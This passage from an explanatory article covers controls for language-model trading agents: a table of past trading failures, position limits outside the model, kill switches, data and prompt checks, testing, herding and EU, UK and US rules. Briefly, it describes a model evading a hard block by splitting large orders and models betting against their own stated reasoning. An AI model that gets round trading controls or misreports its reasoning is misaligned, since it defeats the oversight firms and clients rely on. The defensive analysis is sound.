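| AXA Rosenberg, 2007–2009 | Scaling error between two programs | Reproducing the orders on a separate system | No, because two correct runs can differ |
| United Airlines, 2008 | Old article with a new date | Search for earlier copies of the text | Yes |
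| Flash Crash, 2010 | Selling program ignored the price | Minimum price, or a cap on contracts per minute | Yes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one server | Block on buying more than the customer ordered | Yes |
| Associated Press hoax, 2013 | False report | Second news source | Yes |
| HanMag, 2013 | Zero in a settings box | Permitted price range | Yes |
| Buyers of XIV, 2018 | Frozen index | Second price source | Yes |
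| Interactive Brokers, 2020 | Price feed rejected negative prices | Ban on new positions close to expiry | Yes |
| Zillow, 2021 | Offers were too high | Limit on unsold houses | Yes |
| Two Sigma, 2021–2023 | Unapproved parameters | Daily comparison with the approved values | No, because prompts, tools and the vendor's model matter too |
| Venus, 2022 | Price feed stopped at its minimum | Check on the time of the last update | Yes |
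| Alpha Arena, 2025 | Large positions and frequent trading | Limits on leverage and on the number of trades | Yes |
| Moonwell, 2026 | Ratio treated as a dollar price | Comparison of the new feed with the old one | Yes |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Agent lost track of its wallet | Comparison with the blockchain's record | Yes |

None of these controls improves a forecast. A language model that trades badly within its limits will still lose money, only more slowly.

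### Limits outside the model

Knight Capital's router counted the shares it bought until a change to the same program broke the count. A position limit written into a language model's prompt can fail in a similar way. The model may misread the limit, as some models in Alpha Arena misread their own exit plans, or somebody may delete it while editing the prompt. A limit in separate software between the model and the exchange still works in both cases.

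Separate software also reacts faster than the model. Alpha Arena's program prompted each model for a decision every two to three minutes. HanMag lost more than twice its capital in 143 seconds, so a safeguard that depended on the model's next answer could have come too late to prevent any of the loss.

Researchers who design language-model traders have mostly left such limits out. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs and the published code for seven of them. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. Four lacked a component that their paper or documentation described, and in one of these the missing component was the risk agent. The missing limits are partly excusable because none of the seven programs can send an order to a market. But people building live systems copy these designs, and more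 than 100,000 GitHub users have bookmarked the most popular one.

To estimate the losses that the missing limits could cause, Wang and Saxena recorded how three language models traded a single position, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents made the same decisions. All three models sold everything after one fake headline, and the price crashed in every run with 400 agents. In a simulated crash like that of 2010, without fake news, 400 agents that sold as prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%.

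Automatic order freezes and hard loss limits, both outside the model, removed these effects. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large shares was never triggered in 300 runs with the headline. The size of the simulated crashes depends on assumptions about the agents' holdings and who else is trading, so it is not a forecast. The comparison between controls is more reliable, and it held under 15 different settings.

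The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes two kinds of pre-trade limit in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A *hard block* stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A *soft block* warns the trader, who can still confirm the order and go ahead. If the trader is a language model, the warning is just more text in its prompt and the model may confirm the order for a bad reason, so the warning should go to a person.

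A model might also respond to a hard block by splitting a large order into several small ones. ESMA says traders must not be able to evade a block this way, and expects firms to check the running total as well as each order.

A program should also compare the agent's stated holdings with the broker's record before every order. The comparison needs to allow for orders that the exchange has received but not yet filled, or it will raise frequent false alarms. The broker's record also needs to be current, unlike the slow screen that Knight's staff relied on.

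### Half an hour to stop trading

Most firms that trade by computer have a kill switch, but somebody has to decide to use it. Min and Borch (2022) describe one such decision in detail in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews with market participants at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that uses machine-learning models to trade futures, mainly in Chicago.

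In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that linked Tyler Capital to the United States. Its trading program ran on a server near the Chicago exchange's computers and kept working, but the staff in London could no longer watch it closely. After an automatic alert about the problem, the head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool from the exchange, decided it was not good enough, and used the kill switch. When the cables came back about twelve hours later, the staff checked all the firm's orders against its records.

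These steps were careful, but it took almost 30 minutes to stop trading. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, so at that average rate a 30-minute delay would cost about $300 million. Min and Borch point out that Tyler Capital's trades were not going wrong, and that staff would probably have acted faster otherwise. Even so, a kill switch for a language-model trader should also trigger automatically, for example when the agent's holdings don't match the broker's record or when nobody can monitor it.

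Min and Borch draw on two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts affect each other quickly and in unexpected ways. Other researchers studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that rarely have accidents despite these dangers. They found that staff report small failures early and that the people who know most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank.

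In 2018, Tyler Capital hired an American law firm to simulate a catastrophic trading failure followed by a mock lawsuit. The staff had to relax some of Tyler's controls to make the failure possible, which was reassuring, and they tightened some monitoring procedures afterwards. A firm with a language-model trader could run a similar exercise by giving the model a false balance or cutting off its price feed.

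Tyler Capital agreed to be named and may have wanted to look good. Min and Borch reduced this problem by checking what people told them against incident reports and their own observations. They also say the firm had gone further than most others, so the half-hour delay is probably not unusually long.

### When a stop makes the loss worse

A position limit blocks new purchases, while a stop-loss sells what the trader already owns. A stop-loss set at 25% of capital would have closed Khandani and Lo's simulated fund after its losses on Thursday, August 9, 2007, just before most prices recovered.

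If prices move at random with no trend, a price that has just hit a stop-loss is as likely to finish the day above that level as below it, so the stop neither gains nor loses money on average, apart from trading costs. After forced selling, prices tend to rebound, so the stop loses money on average. A trader may still want one because it can prevent a loss that the account cannot recover from.

Stop orders can also trigger each other, as each sale lowers the price enough to set off the next. Min and Borch note that firms cannot see this coming because the orders stay hidden until the price reaches them. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, describes the same chain reaction as plausible among agents built on similar models but does not report a case.

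A kill switch avoids selling at the bottom because it leaves existing positions open, but a trader with high leverage can still lose everything on them. A low leverage limit therefore makes a kill switch much safer. It also makes a stop-loss less necessary, because the account can survive a larger fall.

### Checks on the data

Old prices are among the easiest faults to catch. ESMA lists warnings about old data feeds among the controls it expects where relevant, even at firms that don't trade by algorithm. For a language-model trader, the program that writes the prompt can check each price's timestamp and withhold the prompt if the price is too old.

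Goehmann suggests in the LSE article that regulators should test trading systems with deliberately faulty data. A firm could test its own agent this way, but it shouldn't rely on the agent to notice bad data. When Li, Zeng and colleagues removed or scrambled the information given to trading agents, most of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

The prompt also has to include current, dated figures for anything else the decision depends on, such as a company's debt, or the model may rely on what it learned in training.

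Range checks are harder to get right. They rejected true prices for XIV, LUNA and the 2020 oil contract. When a price looks suspicious, the safest course for a single trader is to stop opening positions and check a second source. Another language model reading the same feed does not count as a second source.

A sensible pause can do harm if many firms pause at once, as they did in the Flash Crash because two price feeds disagreed. The New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were only about 0.008 seconds late on average, while its public feed was more than 20 seconds late for some shares. The official report did not consider the pauses a dominant cause of the crash, but later research cited by Min and Borch argues that the data problem was critical.

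Min and Borch suggest stronger duties for market makers to keep trading in difficult markets. When they wrote, the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required its derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A stronger duty would help the market, but it would force market makers to keep trading even when they do not trust their data. A small language-model trader does not face this conflict, because nobody depends on its quotes.

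### Prompts, tools and vendors' updates

Two Sigma could have found its altered parameters by comparing them each morning with the approved ones. A firm with a language-model trader needs to protect its prompt in the same way, because the order of a list of prices misled some models in Alpha Arena, and one added rule about cash changed how much Wang's agents invested. The tools the model can use, such as a web search or a calculator, need the same protection.

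A firm can use a hash to check that its prompt and the code of its own tools haven't changed. It can do the same for a model whose parameters are public, if it runs a copy on its own computers. But many firms will rent a model over the internet, and they can't inspect the vendor's copy. Some vendors let customers request a fixed version, but these vendors eventually withdraw old versions.

The firm can instead send the rented model the same test prompts every day and look for changes in its answers. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the firm has to compare how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model has been buying in 60% of runs of one prompt. The table shows how many runs of the old and new versions the firm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change, if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

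| How often the new version buys | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 |
| 70% | about 350 |

The firm can afford a few hundred runs, but with 100 test prompts it should expect about five false alarms a day even if nothing has changed. It therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second round of tests before it stops trading.

ESMA recommends that firms consider new tests after they replace an outside provider, change a data feed or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that small adjustments can accumulate into a large change that nobody has tested. That warning applies directly to prompts, because people often edit them a sentence at a time.

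### Testing a trader whose answers vary

A fair backtest of a language model can use only dates after its training cutoff. Even a good strategy needs four years of results to show that it works, and the vendor may replace the model long before then. The firm then has to restart the test with the new model, so it may never know whether any one version can make money.

Other questions take much less data to answer. A firm can find out within days whether the model reads prices in the right order, sizes its positions as instructed and keeps trading when data are missing. In Alpha Arena, these tests would have exposed several of the errors that Nof1 described, though they would not have identified a profitable model.

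Stress tests also need to change. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some trading firms test their algorithms on historical periods of market stress. A language model's training data may include how those periods ended, so a firm should add invented crises to the tests. The review also reports that firms start with small pilot trades and expand slowly, a practice that carries over unchanged.

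Reproducing orders on a separate system would have exposed AXA Rosenberg's error, but this check is inconclusive for language-model traders because two correct runs of a model can produce different trades. A firm can still check the ordinary software that turns replies into orders if it saves every prompt and reply. Feeding a saved reply into a second copy of that software should produce the same order every time, and a mismatch means a fault in the code, such as a misplaced decimal point. Only the model then needs statistical testing.

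The model's own explanations are weaker evidence, since the agents in Stair AI's football test sometimes bet against their own reasoning.

### Would language-model traders crowd?

Agents that pass all these tests could still buy and sell the same things at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. For each model, they separated the part of its trades that responded to the gap between price and true value from the remainder. If the remainders have variance *s*² and an average correlation of *c*, the variance of the average remainder across *N* traders is

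(1 − *c*) × *s*² / *N* + *c* × *s*²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. In the experiment, *s*² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Using seven models instead of one therefore lowers the variance to about 0.012, and using a thousand would lower it only to 0.010. A firm that asks many models for a second opinion faces the same limit.

The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, so switching vendors may do little to reduce crowding. The comparison covers 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so its results are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The remainders also include reactions to price trends and analysts' views, and some agreement in those reactions may be sensible.

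Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The result reversed when every agent read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

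Both results depend on an artificial setup. The agents saw a figure for the share's fair value, which no real trader has, and the false commentary told them to trade on a lower one. The experiment shows that shared information can steady or destabilise a market of similar agents, but it can't show how often real news would do either.

Other experiments find that language models behave alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found less variety in the models' strategies than in people's, but the models did not reliably produce the large price bubbles that human traders create in the same experiment. According to a study summarised in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), language models keep making similar choices even when a game rewards them for differing, while people spread out, and this habit would be costly in a crowded trade.

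In April 2026, the Bank of England said it was running simulations of AI agents, focusing on herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI could amplify volatility and that agents might require changes to regulation, as Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports. The experiments behind these warnings are all simulations.

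### What the rules require

European rules already cover many language-model traders, although they do not mention AI. Under the MiFID II directive and its technical standards, RTS 6, trading is algorithmic if a program decides any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size. ESMA says this applies even if a person approves the order. The definition excludes a model that only suggests ideas to someone who then trades by hand.

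Firms covered by the rules must limit the price, value and volume of orders, the number of messages they send, and repeated automatic trades. Someone independent of the trader must also monitor trading in real time. A firm that uses an outside company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, and ESMA says the firm should be able to suspend the algorithm without that company's consent. ESMA also tells firms to consider signals from generative AI when setting their limits. Its briefing explains binding rules but is not itself binding. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

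In its 2025 review, the FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms it examined, which trade with their own money, but more weaknesses in testing and documentation. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. This matters for language-model traders because most will depend on a vendor's model.

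In the United States, the market access rule that Knight broke applies to a broker's orders regardless of what produced them. Banks have separate guidance on managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance, SR 11-7 (2011), on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. It recommends that independent experts challenge a model, and that banks compare its output with actual results and consider the risk of several models sharing the same data or assumptions.

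All of this would be useful for a language-model trader, but a footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance leaves the controls for them to a bank's general risk management. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for comments on AI separately.

### Losses that nobody reports

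Almost every case in the table became public because a firm collapsed, broke a rule, ended up in court or lost money publicly. Pittman says errors in investment models are common and routinely corrected, yet the SEC didn't bring its first case over one until 2011. Many other firms have presumably found and fixed similar errors without disclosing them.

The public record makes controls look worse than they are. Suppose that controls catch 990 out of 1,000 faults and the other ten cause large losses. The public record will describe those ten, and in every one of them a control was missing or failed. Tyler Capital's severed cables are a rare known example of a fault that controls caught, and outsiders know about them only because the firm let researchers in.

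Sudden losses are also more likely than slow ones to enter the record. A model that costs its clients half a percent a year may never attract attention, especially if competing models are also doing badly. Language-model traders could easily lose money this way through fees and poor forecasts, and limits on position size would not reveal these losses.

ESMA expects firms to count how often orders trigger their pre-trade controls. If firms published those counts and the number of blocked orders that were real mistakes, outsiders could begin to measure how well the controls work.
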